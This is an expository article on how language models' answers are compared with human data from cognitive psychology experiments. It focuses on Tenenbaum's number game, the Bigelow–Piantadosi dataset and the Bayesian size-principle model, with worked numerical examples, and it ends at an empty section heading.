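# Comparing language models with human data from cognitive psychology experiments

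## What it means to compare a language model with human participants

Cognitive psychology studies how people perceive, remember, reason and decide, largely through experiments in which volunteers complete short, controlled tasks. Since the early 2020s, researchers have given many of these tasks to large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and measured how closely the models' answers resemble people's.

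These comparisons measure the *behavioural match*, which is how similar a model's answers are to people's on the same items. Many papers call it "behavioural alignment". Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, distinguish that term from "alignment" in safety research, which concerns whether a model complies with human preferences and values. A match is also different from accuracy, because a model that correctly answers a question most people get wrong matches them poorly.

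### What an experiment records

An experiment consists of trials. On each trial, a participant sees or hears something (the stimulus) and does something measurable (the response). Binz and colleagues reproduce part of one session from a study of word recognition, in which participants press the E key if the letters on the screen form an English word and the R key if they do not. One participant pressed R for *bunkpunk*, E for *bloodshed* and, incorrectly, R for *seaplane*.

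The answer to *seaplane* is a mistake, but it stays in the data because the model is compared with what people did, whether or not they were right. Many experiments also use questions that have no correct answer, such as how much blame someone deserves or how to interpret a sentence.

A single response is weak evidence because people differ from one another and the same person may answer differently on another day. Researchers often work with the *response proportion*, the share of participants who gave a certain answer to an item. If 28 of 40 people say a ball made a machine start, the response proportion for "the ball" is 0.70. In the number game, people see a few numbers that follow an unstated rule and judge whether another number follows it too. Eric Bigelow and Steven Piantadosi have published 272,700 yes/no answers to such questions.

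Averaging across participants can hide differences between them. Proportions near 0.5 on a series of items can mean that everyone was guessing, or that half of the participants consistently followed one rule and half another. Researchers need each participant's answer on each trial to tell these cases apart.

### What a language model produces

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A separate step uses these probabilities to pick one token and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the computation on the longer text, so a whole answer takes many rounds.

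A setting called temperature controls how randomly the program picks each token. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt (the text that the researcher supplies) should lead to the same answer each time. At higher temperatures it sometimes picks less probable tokens, so repeated runs differ. Each pick depends on all the text so far, so intermediate steps that a model writes out can affect its final answer. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, compare this to a person working through a problem on a notepad.

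A person gives one response per trial, while a model has a probability for every possible response and can generate any number of written answers. It is unclear what counts as a "participant" on the model's side. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) asked whether GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, should count as one participant or many, but left the question open. GPT-3 is a single system, but its training text came from many writers.

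The model's training also matters. A *base model* has learned only to predict the next token of text. A *post-trained model* is a base model that its developers have trained further, for instance to follow instructions, reason step by step or act as an assistant. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's outputs, and further training then steers the model towards outputs that people would rate highly (Lin, 2025, *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*).

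A base model is trained to predict text as people wrote it, including their habits and errors, whereas post-training usually rewards correct or helpful answers. In almost every direct comparison that Binz and colleagues ran, the post-trained model matched people less well than its base model did.

### Three purposes that need different evidence

Researchers compare language models with human participants for different reasons, and a result that is adequate for one purpose may be useless for another. Ong (2024), in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, distinguishes between studying the models themselves ("GPT-ology"), using their answers in place of human ones ("silicon sampling"), and using them as computational models of human cognition.

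Researchers who want to describe an AI system can compare its behaviour with human data. Binz and Schulz argue that psychology experiments suit this work because they are designed to distinguish between different ways of solving a task, whereas ordinary benchmarks mostly count correct answers. This aim requires comparatively modest evidence. Researchers need to show that the model's pattern of responses persists when the task is reworded and does not come from memorised text. A clear mismatch with the human data is as informative as a match. The findings date quickly because, as Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *COGGYM*, conclusions about a few models at one moment lose relevance as companies release new ones.

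Using a model as a stand-in for participants is much riskier, because the researcher wants to learn about people but lacks the human answers that would expose an error. The appeal is that simulated answers are cheap and arrive almost at once. Researchers often show that a model resembles people in one setting and then rely on it in a related setting without human data. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argue that observed similarity does not justify this step. Drawing on econometric work by Ludwig and colleagues, they set out two conditions: the model's training data must not contain the scenarios in question, and replacing human answers with model answers must leave the estimate of interest unchanged.

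The requirement about estimates is strict because a model can be right on average and still give the wrong result. Suppose supporters of one party donate $4 more than everyone else, and a model overstates their donations by $1 and understates everyone else's by $1. If the groups are the same size, the errors cancel out in the overall average, but the simulated difference between the groups is $6 instead of $4. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate produced an estimate with a bias of roughly 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time, instead of 95%.

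Hullman and colleagues also report on a large replication by Cui and colleagues, who ran 156 published studies on language models. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people, depending on the model. A researcher with only the simulated results would have had trouble telling real effects from absent ones. As a remedy, Hullman and colleagues favour statistical calibration, in which researchers collect human answers for part of the sample, use them to estimate how the model errs, and correct the final estimate. This still requires human participants, but fewer.

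The most ambitious purpose is to propose a language model as a model of the mind. This requires claiming that the process by which the model reaches its answers resembles the human process in some way. Matching answers alone cannot establish this, since two quite different computations can return the same output. Hagendorff and colleagues reported strikingly human-like errors in GPT-3 but cautioned that AI "typically operates in fundamentally different ways".

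Some of the further evidence has to come from inside the model. Lin describes *probing*, in which researchers train a small classifier to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's internal states. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can test for use with causal interventions, in which they alter a component and observe how the answers change. Both methods require access to the model's internals. Behaviour also matters, particularly under conditions where rival explanations predict different answers. The dispute over Centaur, a language model trained further on data from psychology experiments, is largely about such conditions.

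### From single problems to large datasets

In early studies, researchers gave language models famous problems from the psychology literature as text. Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 twelve *vignettes*, short descriptions of a hypothetical situation followed by a question. In one, the Linda problem, participants read that Linda is outspoken, bright and politically active, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or both a bank teller and an active feminist. People tend to choose the second option, and so did GPT-3, but it cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. GPT-3 answered six of the twelve problems correctly, and Binz and Schulz could describe all twelve answers as human-like.

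That perfect score is partly due to the criterion, which accepted any answer that was either correct or a common human mistake. For example, in Wason's card selection task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the participant must say which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one face has an even number on the other. GPT-3 chose the correct cards, A and 7, whereas most people choose A and 4. With only one answer per problem, it was impossible to tell whether the model gave each answer as often as people do.

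Binz and Schulz also had doubts, because the problems were so well known that GPT-3's training text may well have contained them, and because small changes led to very different answers. The model chose A and K when the cards were in the order 4, 7, A, K. When asked for the probability that a cab in an accident was black, in a city where 15% of the cabs are blue and 85% are green, it answered 20%. In their preprint, Binz and Schulz (2022) concluded that they could not tell from the vignettes whether GPT-3 was reasoning or merely repeating its training data.

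They therefore turned to experiments in which a program generates the text of each trial, including more than 13,000 choices between pairs of gambles. The largest version of GPT-3 chose better than chance but worse than people, and showed three of six known human biases. Another task required repeated choices between two options with unknown payouts. GPT-3 did better than people over the whole experiment, but comparing total performance alone would have missed a difference in how they chose. People try the less familiar option more often when they have more choices ahead of them, and GPT-3 did not.

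Hagendorff and colleagues commissioned new test items to avoid using familiar ones. Earlier work had relied on the three questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which invite a quick wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, not 10. Three items are too few for meaningful statistics, and they were probably in the models' training data. The new set had 150 items in the same style and 50 questions that contain a false assumption, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. A series of OpenAI models and 455 people answered them.

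On the reflection items, people gave the tempting wrong answer 55% of the time and the correct one 38% of the time. A late version of GPT-3 gave the tempting answer 80% of the time and the correct one 5% of the time, while ChatGPT running on GPT-4 gave them 0% and 96% of the time. None of the models reproduced the human mix of answers. GPT-3 made a human-like kind of mistake, but made it more often than people did.

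Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies, only one of which compared models and people on novel scenarios. Wu and colleagues describe separate studies of isolated phenomena, each with its own set-up, that produced conflicting findings. Largely for this reason, researchers began to pool trial-level data from many experiments in collections such as Psych-201, which has 208,021 participants, and CogGym, which has 258 experiments from 100 papers.

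### The chain of comparison

Every comparison has five linked parts: human data, prompt, readout, score and conclusion. An error in any of them can produce a false match or hide a real one.

The human data have to come from people, and researchers can no longer safely assume this when they collect data online. Hagendorff and colleagues recruited 500 participants and excluded 45 who said they had used a language model or another outside resource. Keeping their answers could have mixed machine output into the human baseline. Human data are also noisy, yet few of the studies that Hullman and colleagues examined considered how uncertain their human results were.

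Next, the researcher turns the experiment into a prompt, ideally with the same instructions, stimuli and response options that people had. Wu and colleagues warn that mismatches at this stage can systematically distort the comparison. In CogGym, a single specification of the experiment generates both the web page for participants and the prompt for the model. Even one added sentence can change a model's answers. When Hagendorff and colleagues appended "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to the reflection items, the late GPT-3 model gave tempting wrong answers 29% of the time, down from 80%.

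The *readout* is how the researcher gets the model's answer, or its probability of an answer. If 60% of people say yes to an item and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, a researcher who reads the probabilities will find an exact match. A researcher who collects written answers at temperature 0 will get "yes" every time, and may conclude that the model's answers vary far less than people's.

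Researchers then have to decide when a model's answer counts as the same as a person's. One trick question was which artist designed la Sagrada Família, "located in Madrid". A model that simply answers "Gaudí" appears to have missed the false assumption, as people often do, but it may have no information that the church is in Barcelona. Hagendorff and colleagues asked about the location separately, and when a model got this wrong, they no longer counted its first answer as the human-like error.

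Finally, the conclusion can be wrong even when every earlier link holds. Two of the smaller GPT-3 versions answered 15% of the reflection items correctly. All but one of those correct answers came on a type of item where repeating the most frequent number in the question gives the right answer, and these models tended to repeat such numbers in other tasks too.

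## The number game and its dataset of human answers

In the number game, a computer program produces numbers from 1 to 100 according to an unstated rule. A participant sees a few of these numbers (the *set*) and judges whether the program would also produce another number (the *target*). Someone who sees 60, 80, 10 and 30 will probably accept 20 and reject 53, while someone who sees 60, 52, 57 and 55 will probably accept 53 and reject 20.

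The game suits comparisons with language models because a trial fits in a line or two of text. The game also has no logically correct answer. As Tenenbaum (1999) notes in *A Bayesian Framework for Concept Learning*, the doctoral thesis behind the game, 2⁹⁶ collections of numbers from 1 to 100 are consistent with any four examples. People nevertheless settle on a few natural candidates, such as the multiples of ten, and their answers are evidence of which ones.

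### Tenenbaum's original experiment

Eight people from the community around the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took part in the original experiment. Tenenbaum told them that each program accepted only certain numbers, and gave four sample rules. Two were about arithmetic (even numbers, powers of 3) and two about size (between 30 and 45, less than 10), so that the instructions would not favour either kind. Participants then saw numbers that the instructions described as random examples of what a program accepted.

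Two of the eight sets, {16} and {60}, contained a single number, and participants always saw these first. The other six contained four numbers each and came in pairs that shared a number. In one pair, {16, 8, 2, 64} fits a simple arithmetic rule, while {16, 23, 19, 20} fits no such rule but consists of numbers close together.

For each set, participants rated 30 targets on a scale from 1 to 7. Each point on the scale had a suggested probability, such as less than 5% for 1, 50% for 4 and more than 95% for 7. Tenenbaum chose the targets partly based on the theory he was testing, and included all the numbers it predicted people would find fairly likely, along with several unlikely ones.

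After a single number, people rated most targets similarly and rather low. They slightly preferred numbers close to the example or arithmetically related to it. Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* reports that after {16}, they rated 8 above 9, and 17 above 87. After {16, 8, 2, 64}, they rated the powers of two near the top of the scale and nearly everything else near the bottom, even though "even numbers" also fits all four examples. After {16, 23, 19, 20}, ratings fell with distance from the examples and dropped below the midpoint of the scale about two or three numbers beyond either end of the set.

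After people saw {60, 52, 57, 55}, their ratings changed abruptly at 50 and 60 instead of falling smoothly, apparently because they treated round numbers as natural boundaries. Tenenbaum's model gave round numbers no special weight, so even this small experiment revealed an effect that the theory had missed. But the experiment used only eight sets, which Tenenbaum had designed to bring out either a rule or a gradient, so it could not show how people respond to sets that were not chosen this way.

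### The design of the 2016 dataset

In *A Large Dataset of Generalization Patterns in the Number Game*, Bigelow and Piantadosi (2016) ran a version of the game with 606 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They replaced the seven-point scale with a yes-or-no choice. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) gives the question about each target as "is it likely to generate this number next?"

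The 255 sets contain one to four numbers each. Some are single numbers, and the rest come from 79 concepts. Bigelow and Piantadosi built these concepts by applying functions to basic categories such as all numbers, odd numbers, squares and primes (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025, *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*). The simplest function leaves the numbers unchanged. Another, f(n) = 2ⁿ + 1, turns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into 3, 5, 9, 17 and 33. Many of the resulting sets have no obvious rule, which makes them a broader test than Tenenbaum's hand-picked examples.

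Bigelow and Piantadosi divided the sets into 17 groups of 15. Each worker received one group and judged 30 targets for every set in it, which makes 450 answers per worker and 272,700 in total. After trimming, 253,564 answers (about 93%) remained. The 255 sets and 100 possible targets make 25,500 combinations, with about ten answers each.

| | Tenenbaum | Bigelow and Piantadosi |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 8 people from the MIT community | 606 Mechanical Turk workers |
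| Sets | 8, with one or four numbers | 255, with one to four numbers |
| Sets per participant | 8 | 15 |
| Targets per set and participant | 30 | 30 |
| Response | Rating from 1 to 7 | Yes or no |
| Total responses | 1,920 | 272,700 |
| Combinations of set and target | 240 | 25,500 |
| Responses per combination | 8 | About 10 |

The number of people who answered for each combination of set and target barely changed. Nearly all of the additional data came from covering more sets and all 100 targets. This breadth helps in comparing models, because a model that does well on a few famous sets may do badly on the rest.

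The dataset is less useful for studying individuals. Each worker judged only 30 of the 100 targets for a set, so a researcher has to combine answers from different people to get the full pattern. There are six powers of two from 2 to 64, and a worker with 30 evenly spread targets would have seen about two of them, which is very little evidence for deciding whether that person was following the powers-of-two rule.

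### Patterns in the human answers

Bigelow and Piantadosi found both kinds of behaviour that Tenenbaum had described. Some patterns of answers follow rules such as "even numbers", and others depend on distance, as in "numbers near 50".

Three of the sets, {3, 63}, {33, 3} and {93, 43, 83, 53}, illustrate how the examples constrain the possible rules. Every number in them ends in 3. The numbers in the two shorter sets are also multiples of 3, so someone who sees {3, 63} has a good reason to accept 27. In the longest set, 43, 53 and 83 are not multiples of 3, so only looser rules, such as "odd numbers", support accepting 27. A target of 73 fits "ends in 3", but that rule is far more convincing after four examples than after two. The distance between the numbers also matters, since a program that produces only numbers below 40 could generate {33, 3} but not {3, 63}.

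People do not always choose the rule that a mathematician might. Lake and colleagues examine the answers to {66, 78}. Both numbers are multiples of 6, but most participants either missed this rule or found it less compelling than "even numbers". For {8, 80, 48}, which are all multiples of 8, people also accepted other even numbers, numbers ending in 8 and all the numbers in the 80s. The last two groups together make up all the numbers that contain the digit 8, as the three examples do, so some participants may have been looking at how the numbers are written and not at their arithmetic.

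Sets of one or two numbers are especially informative about what people expect before they see any examples. The number 16 is even, a square, a power of two and a multiple of 4, and it is close to 15 and 17. The set {16} fits all of these rules, so a participant's answers depend heavily on which rules seemed plausible beforehand. A set of four numbers such as {16, 8, 2, 64} excludes many more rules, so people with different expectations can give the same answers.

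Bazigaran and Sohn show people's answers when the only example was 10, 15 or 43. People accepted targets near the example, but also more distant ones that shared a property with it, such as being a multiple of five. With two examples, the balance between nearness and shared properties depended on how far apart the examples were. After {10, 3}, acceptance mostly declined with distance, whereas after {70, 15}, people tended towards a rule that fitted both numbers.

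A more recent analysis found another such expectation. Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, let AI agents propose and test theories of the answers. In an exploratory search, they found that people who had seen a single example accepted its factors more often than the best of three earlier models predicted. For example, someone who has seen only 60 might accept 12 or 15. This preference comes from the participants, so it can appear even if no set in the dataset is about factors.

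In *Inferring priors in compositional cognitive models*, Bigelow and Piantadosi used about 250,000 of the answers to estimate how readily people expect a rule to involve operations such as addition or multiplication. They analysed the answers with a Bayesian model, which weighs possible rules by their initial plausibility and their fit to the examples. The model's average predictions correlated highly with the human answers, but one version, which strongly favoured building rules out of such operations, did not reproduce some of the patterns in those answers.

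### What the answers cannot show

The dataset has no answer key. Most sets come from a known concept, but participants could not identify it with certainty and often had no good reason to guess it. For example, 3, 17 and 33 all fit 2ⁿ + 1, but a participant who sees only 3 and 33 and rejects 17 has not made a mistake, because "ends in 3" is at least as sensible a guess. Scoring people or language models by whether they recover the original concept would therefore not measure how well they reason.

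The answers also don't show any one person's degree of belief. Tenenbaum's participants could say that a target had a 30% chance, but the Mechanical Turk workers had to choose yes or no. Suppose ten people all think that a target has a 40% chance, and each says yes only to numbers that seem more likely than not. The proportion of yes answers would be 0, although their average belief is 0.4. A language model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 would match these people's beliefs but not their recorded answers.

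The wording also adds some uncertainty. A program that picks at random from the 50 even numbers has only a 2% chance of generating any particular one next, so no even number would literally be "likely". Participants evidently judged whether the target belonged with the examples, but they may have differed in how sure they had to be before saying yes. Some may also have read the set as a sequence. Someone who read 10, 20, 30 that way might accept 40 as the next number and reject 90, even though both are multiples of ten.

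Each combination has about ten answers, so one person can change the response proportion by about ten percentage points. In one item that Wu and colleagues include in CogGym, two out of 11 people (18%) said yes to 41 after seeing {15, 39, 35}. One more yes would have raised the proportion to 27%. Chance alone can produce differences of this size, so these proportions are rough estimates. Averages over many targets are much more stable because each set has more than 1,000 answers in total.

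Researchers who reuse the data handle these small numbers of answers differently. Bazigaran and Sohn average the answers, with at least nine per target. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025) takes a majority vote, so a six-to-five split counts the same as a unanimous answer. It also reports an average of 12 judgments per combination, but 272,700 answers over 25,500 combinations average about 10.7. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) counts 575 participants and an average of 10.15 answers. Papers that cite the number game data may therefore compare their models with somewhat different human baselines.

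Bigelow and Piantadosi had to reject some workers, and an error affected the randomisation. Anyone reusing the data should check whether either problem affects the items they use. About 36 workers judged each group of 15 sets, so a careless worker, or one who said yes to almost everything, influenced the results for all 15. A difference in results between two sets from separate groups could also be partly due to differences between the people who judged them.

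The participants were based in the United States, had a mean age of 34, and 97.4% of them were native English speakers. This sample is more varied than eight people around one university, but it cannot show how people in general play the game. The data appeared in March 2016, years before workers could have used a chatbot to do the task, but they have been freely available ever since, so a language model may have been trained on them.

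The release also includes reaction times and participants' written descriptions of the sets. The descriptions can help distinguish rules that lead to similar answers. In Tenenbaum's experiment, participants' descriptions supported the idea that they had given special weight to multiples of ten. For {8, 80, 48}, descriptions could help determine whether people had the digit 8 in mind or were combining several rules.

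Reaction times can help identify workers who answered too quickly to have considered the question. Slow answers may also indicate that people found an item difficult, which a yes or no alone doesn't show. Reaction times are harder to use in a comparison with language models, because the time a model takes depends partly on its hardware and software. Wu and colleagues compare only the answers in their evaluation.

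## How a Bayesian model predicts answers in the number game

Tenenbaum explained people's answers with a Bayesian model that starts with a list of rules the program might be following, each with a probability. The examples change these probabilities, which then determine how likely any other number is to fit the program's rule. Researchers now use versions of this model as a benchmark for both people and language models. The Bayesian model specifies which answers follow from certain assumptions, but it doesn't describe the mental steps people take to reach their answers.

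### Hypotheses and their prior probabilities

Each *hypothesis* in the model is a collection of numbers that the program might accept. To decide which hypotheses to include, Tenenbaum drew on studies in which people judged how similar the digits from 0 to 9 are to one another. A statistical analysis of those judgments had produced two kinds of groups: digits that share a mathematical property, such as 2, 4 and 8, and consecutive digits, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4.

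He extended both kinds to the numbers from 1 to 100, which gave 5,083 hypotheses. The 33 mathematical hypotheses include odd, even, square, cube and prime numbers, multiples and powers of small numbers, and numbers with the same last digit. The other 5,050 are all the possible intervals, from a single number to the whole range.

The list of hypotheses limits what the model can predict. For instance, it does not include "contains the digit 8", so the model cannot easily reproduce people's answers to {8, 80, 48}.

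The *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before any examples appear. If all 5,083 hypotheses had the same prior, the mathematical ones would have a combined probability of less than 1%. Tenenbaum therefore gave them a total share, λ, and divided it equally among them. The intervals receive the remaining 1 − λ, in proportion to

(|h| / σ²) × e^(−|h|/σ)

where |h| is how many numbers the interval contains and σ is the size that the formula favours most. Tenenbaum presented results for λ = 1/2 and σ = 10. With these values, each mathematical hypothesis has a prior of about 0.015, roughly 150 times that of the average interval.

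### The size principle

The *likelihood* is the probability of seeing these particular examples if a hypothesis is true. The model assumes that the program picks each example at random from the numbers it accepts. A program that accepts 50 numbers has a 1 in 50 chance of picking any one of them, so for a set X of n examples,

P(X | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

if the hypothesis contains all the examples, and 0 if it does not.

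This formula leads to the *size principle*, by which each example gives more support to smaller hypotheses than to larger ones, as long as they fit the examples. Suppose the program produces 16, 32, 2 and 8. All four are even, but they are also powers of two, as are only six of the 50 even numbers. If the program were picking even numbers at random, the chance that all four would come from those six is (6/50)⁴, or about 1 in 4,800. The examples support "powers of two" more strongly than "even numbers" because "powers of two" doesn't require such a coincidence.

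Bayes' rule combines the prior and the likelihood into the *posterior*, the probability of a hypothesis after the examples:

P(h | X) = P(X | h) × P(h) / Σ P(X | h′) × P(h′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all hypotheses and makes the posteriors add up to 1.

The model then predicts whether a new number, y, belongs with the examples by adding up the posteriors of all the hypotheses that contain y:

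P(y belongs | X) = Σ P(h | X), for every h that contains y

This is the *posterior predictive probability*. An online tutorial, *The Number Game & the Size Principle*, compares it to a weighted vote.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only three hypotheses, each with a prior of 1/3:

- the powers of two from 2 to 64 (6 numbers)
- the even numbers (50 numbers)
- the interval from 2 to 32 (31 numbers)

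After {16}, the likelihoods are 1/6, 1/50 and 1/31, or about 0.167, 0.020 and 0.032. The priors are equal and cancel out, so dividing each likelihood by their sum, 0.219, gives the posteriors 0.76, 0.09 and 0.15.

The number 10 is even and lies between 2 and 32, but it is not a power of two. Its probability of belonging is therefore 0.09 + 0.15 = 0.24. The number 64 is a power of two and even but lies outside the interval, so its probability is 0.76 + 0.09 = 0.85. The same calculation for longer sets gives these results:

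| Examples | Posterior: powers of two | Posterior: even numbers | Posterior: 2 to 32 | 10 belongs | 64 belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {16} | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| {16, 8} | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| {16, 32, 2, 8} | 0.998 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.999 |

Bigelow and Piantadosi's published dataset includes all three sets, so researchers can compare these predictions with human answers. All three hypotheses contain every example in the table, so no example rules any of them out, and the predictions change only because of the size principle.

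With the full list of hypotheses, the probabilities after a single example are more spread out. Gureckis Lab's *Bayesian Number Game*, an interactive version of the model with λ = 2/3, gives posteriors after {16} of 0.33 for powers of 4, 0.16 for powers of 2, 0.10 each for squares and numbers ending in 6, 0.08 for multiples of 8, 0.04 for multiples of 4 and 0.02 for even numbers. The remaining 0.17 or so is spread over the 1,360 intervals that contain 16. The probability of belonging to the concept is now 0.09 for 10 and 0.74 for 64. It is 0.15 for 17, which fits none of the mathematical hypotheses that contain 16 but falls within many of the intervals.

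These intervals also explain why people's answers sometimes fall off gradually with distance from the examples. After {16, 23, 19, 20}, the smallest interval that fits runs from 16 to 23 and has eight numbers. The interval from 15 to 24 has ten, so the four examples favour the smaller one by a factor of only (10/8)⁴, or about 2.4. Many overlapping intervals therefore remain plausible. Most of them include a number just outside the examples, but only a few include a distant one, so the average over the intervals declines gradually. After {16, 8, 2, 64}, "powers of two" is so much smaller than "even numbers" that it gets most of the weight in the average, and the predicted probability is close to 1 for powers of two and close to 0 for other numbers.

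Tenenbaum also tested two reduced versions of the model. One kept the averaging but dropped the size principle, so additional examples could only rule hypotheses out, without changing the relative probabilities of those that remained. The other kept the size principle but used only the smallest hypothesis that fit the examples. After {16}, that hypothesis is the interval containing only 16, so this version rejects every other number. The full model matched his participants' ratings better than either reduced version.

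### Strong and weak sampling

The size principle depends on how the examples were chosen. If the program picks them from the numbers it accepts, psychologists call this *strong sampling*. In *weak sampling*, someone picks a number such as 16 for an unrelated reason, and the program only confirms that it accepts 16. A program for even numbers and a program for powers of two would both confirm 16, so the answer favours neither.

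Under weak sampling, every hypothesis that fits the examples has the same likelihood. In the worked example, all three posteriors stay at 1/3 however many of the examples a person has seen. The probability that 10 belongs is 0.67 after each of the three sets, whereas under strong sampling it falls from 0.24 to 0.002.

People may also assume something in between, for instance because they suspect that some examples are near-copies of others and add little information. Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, describe this with a parameter θ, the probability that any given example comes from strong sampling. For the numbers from 1 to 100, the likelihood of one example that fits the hypothesis becomes

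(1 − θ) × 1/100 + θ × 1/|h|

Setting θ = 1 gives strong sampling, and θ = 0 gives weak sampling. With θ = 0.2, the probability that 10 belongs in the worked example is 0.39 after {16}, 0.17 after {16, 8} and 0.02 after {16, 32, 2, 8}. Even a small amount of strong sampling leads to the same conclusion, but it takes more examples.

Navarro and colleagues estimated θ for individual people, using tasks other than the number game. In the first experiment, 22 students saw, for example, a few temperatures at which a bacterium can survive, and judged how likely it was to survive at others. The researchers then added more examples. If people assume strong sampling to any degree, extra examples within the same range should make them less willing to accept values outside it. The average judgment did fall, but by only 2.3 percentage points from one stage to the next.

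Participants varied widely around the average. Some barely changed their judgments as the examples accumulated (θ near 0), while others changed them about as much as strong sampling implies (θ near 1). Most had a θ below 1. The values also depended on the scenario, and were higher for a question about the hours when an animal forages than for questions about bacteria or soil.

A second experiment tested whether the cover story mattered. Some of the 20 participants read that a helpful local guide had given them samples of food, which suggests strong sampling. Others read that they had collected the samples themselves, more or less at random. The story had no detectable effect on θ. The arrangement of the examples seemed to matter more, although the evidence was borderline.

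These estimates may not carry over to the number game. The participants judged values on a continuous scale, with no mathematical rules to consider, and in the first experiment nobody told them where the examples came from. Participants in the number game know that a program produced the numbers, and Tenenbaum described his examples as random. Still, people may differ in how much weight they give such information, in which case a response proportion combines answers based on different assumptions.

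### Fitting the prior to human answers

Researchers can estimate the prior from people's answers instead of choosing it in advance. They calculate the model's predictions under one prior, compare them with the human data, then change the prior and repeat. The prior whose predictions best match the data is an estimate of what people expected before seeing any examples.

The set {66, 78} shows why this may be necessary. There are 16 multiples of 6 and 50 even numbers from 1 to 100, so two examples favour "multiples of 6" by a factor of (50/16)², or about 10. In the version of the model that Lake and colleagues used, "multiples of 6" had a posterior of 0.53 and "even numbers" only 0.05, although people mostly answered as if the rule were "even numbers". The two hypotheses would be equally probable if the prior for "even numbers" were about ten times as high.

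Weak sampling could explain the same answers, because it keeps "even numbers" and "multiples of 6" equally probable without any change to the prior. Navarro and colleagues show that this ambiguity is general, since for a single set of examples, a stronger expectation of small hypotheses has much the same effect as a higher θ. Researchers can separate the effects of the prior and the sampling assumption by varying the number of examples. After four multiples of 6, the size principle favours "multiples of 6" by a factor of about 95, so a tenfold advantage in the prior no longer keeps "even numbers" equally probable. Someone who assumes weak sampling would still have no reason to prefer "multiples of 6".

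Researchers have fitted the prior at several levels of detail. Bazigaran and Sohn adjusted only λ and a noise parameter. They tried eight values of each, searched more finely around the best ones, and kept the pair whose predictions were closest to the human response proportions. The λ that best fitted the human data was 0.9, which suggests that people expect mathematical rules much more than intervals. However, this value is meaningful only within their model. For example, Bazigaran and Sohn divided the intervals' share of the prior equally among all intervals, whereas Tenenbaum favoured intervals of about ten numbers.

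*Inferring priors in compositional cognitive models* estimates how strongly people expect operations such as addition, and the prior of a rule depends on the operations it contains. For instance, the rule 2ⁿ + 1 uses both a power and an addition, so it is less probable if people seldom expect addition. A few such estimates can determine the priors of very many rules, including rules that no one has listed in advance.

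In their most detailed fit, Lake and colleagues used the answers to 178 sets to estimate a separate prior for each of 5,084 hypotheses. The fitted priors predicted the answers to 51 other sets about as well as the original prior did. Evidently, people depart from the model partly for reasons other than which hypotheses they favour beforehand. Thousands of priors are also hard to estimate from 178 sets, because many intervals differ by only one or two numbers and so make almost the same predictions.

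### From a belief to a yes or no

The model outputs a degree of belief, whereas the later dataset contains only yes or no answers. Predicting those answers from the model requires a *response rule*, an assumption about how people turn a belief into an answer. Without one, a probability of 0.24 that 10 belongs does not predict that 24% of people will say yes.

Under *probability matching*, a person who believes something with probability 0.24 says yes 24% of the time, so the predicted proportion of yes responses is 0.24. Under a *threshold* rule, a person says yes whenever the probability exceeds their threshold. If everyone's threshold is 0.5, nobody accepts 10 and everybody accepts 64. If thresholds differ between people, the predicted proportion of yes responses for 10 is the share of people whose threshold is below 0.24.

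Some answers also come from inattention or a slip of the finger. Lake and colleagues allow for this with a *lapse rate*, ε, the probability that a person answers at random. If p is the probability of a yes without lapses, the predicted proportion becomes

(1 − ε) × p + ε/2

Lapses pull every proportion towards one half. With a lapse rate of 0.15 and probability matching, the prediction for 10 rises from 0.24 to 0.28, and the prediction for 64 falls from 0.85 to 0.80. Lapses matter most for numbers that almost nobody should accept. For example, after {16, 32, 2, 8}, the prediction for 10 rises from 0.002 to 0.08.

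Bazigaran and Sohn treat noise differently. In their model, the probability of a yes is 1 under a hypothesis that includes the number and small, but not zero, under one that excludes it. They also allow for some random examples when calculating the likelihood. They too estimated the noise in people's answers at 0.15, but with that value their formulas give 10 a probability of 0.36 after {16} in the worked example, not 0.28. Lapse rates from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

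Researchers can rarely identify the response rule from a single item when each target has about ten answers. If each of ten people independently has a 24% chance of saying yes, there is about a 6% chance that none of them will. Researchers need to check across many items with similar predicted probabilities whether the response proportions follow those probabilities or jump from near 0 to near 1.

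Differences between people can also produce a gradual pattern, so such a pattern does not establish probability matching. Suppose 24% of participants assume weak sampling, the rest assume strong sampling, and everyone says yes when their probability is above 0.5. After {16}, the weak-sampling group gives 10 a probability of 0.67 and accepts it, while the strong-sampling group gives it 0.24 and rejects it. The proportion who accept 10 is therefore 0.24, the same as if everyone had used strong sampling and probability matching. The two explanations predict different results after {16, 32, 2, 8}, when 24% of the mixed group would still accept 10, whereas strong sampling with probability matching predicts about 0.2%.

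## Putting the experiment to a language model and reading its answer

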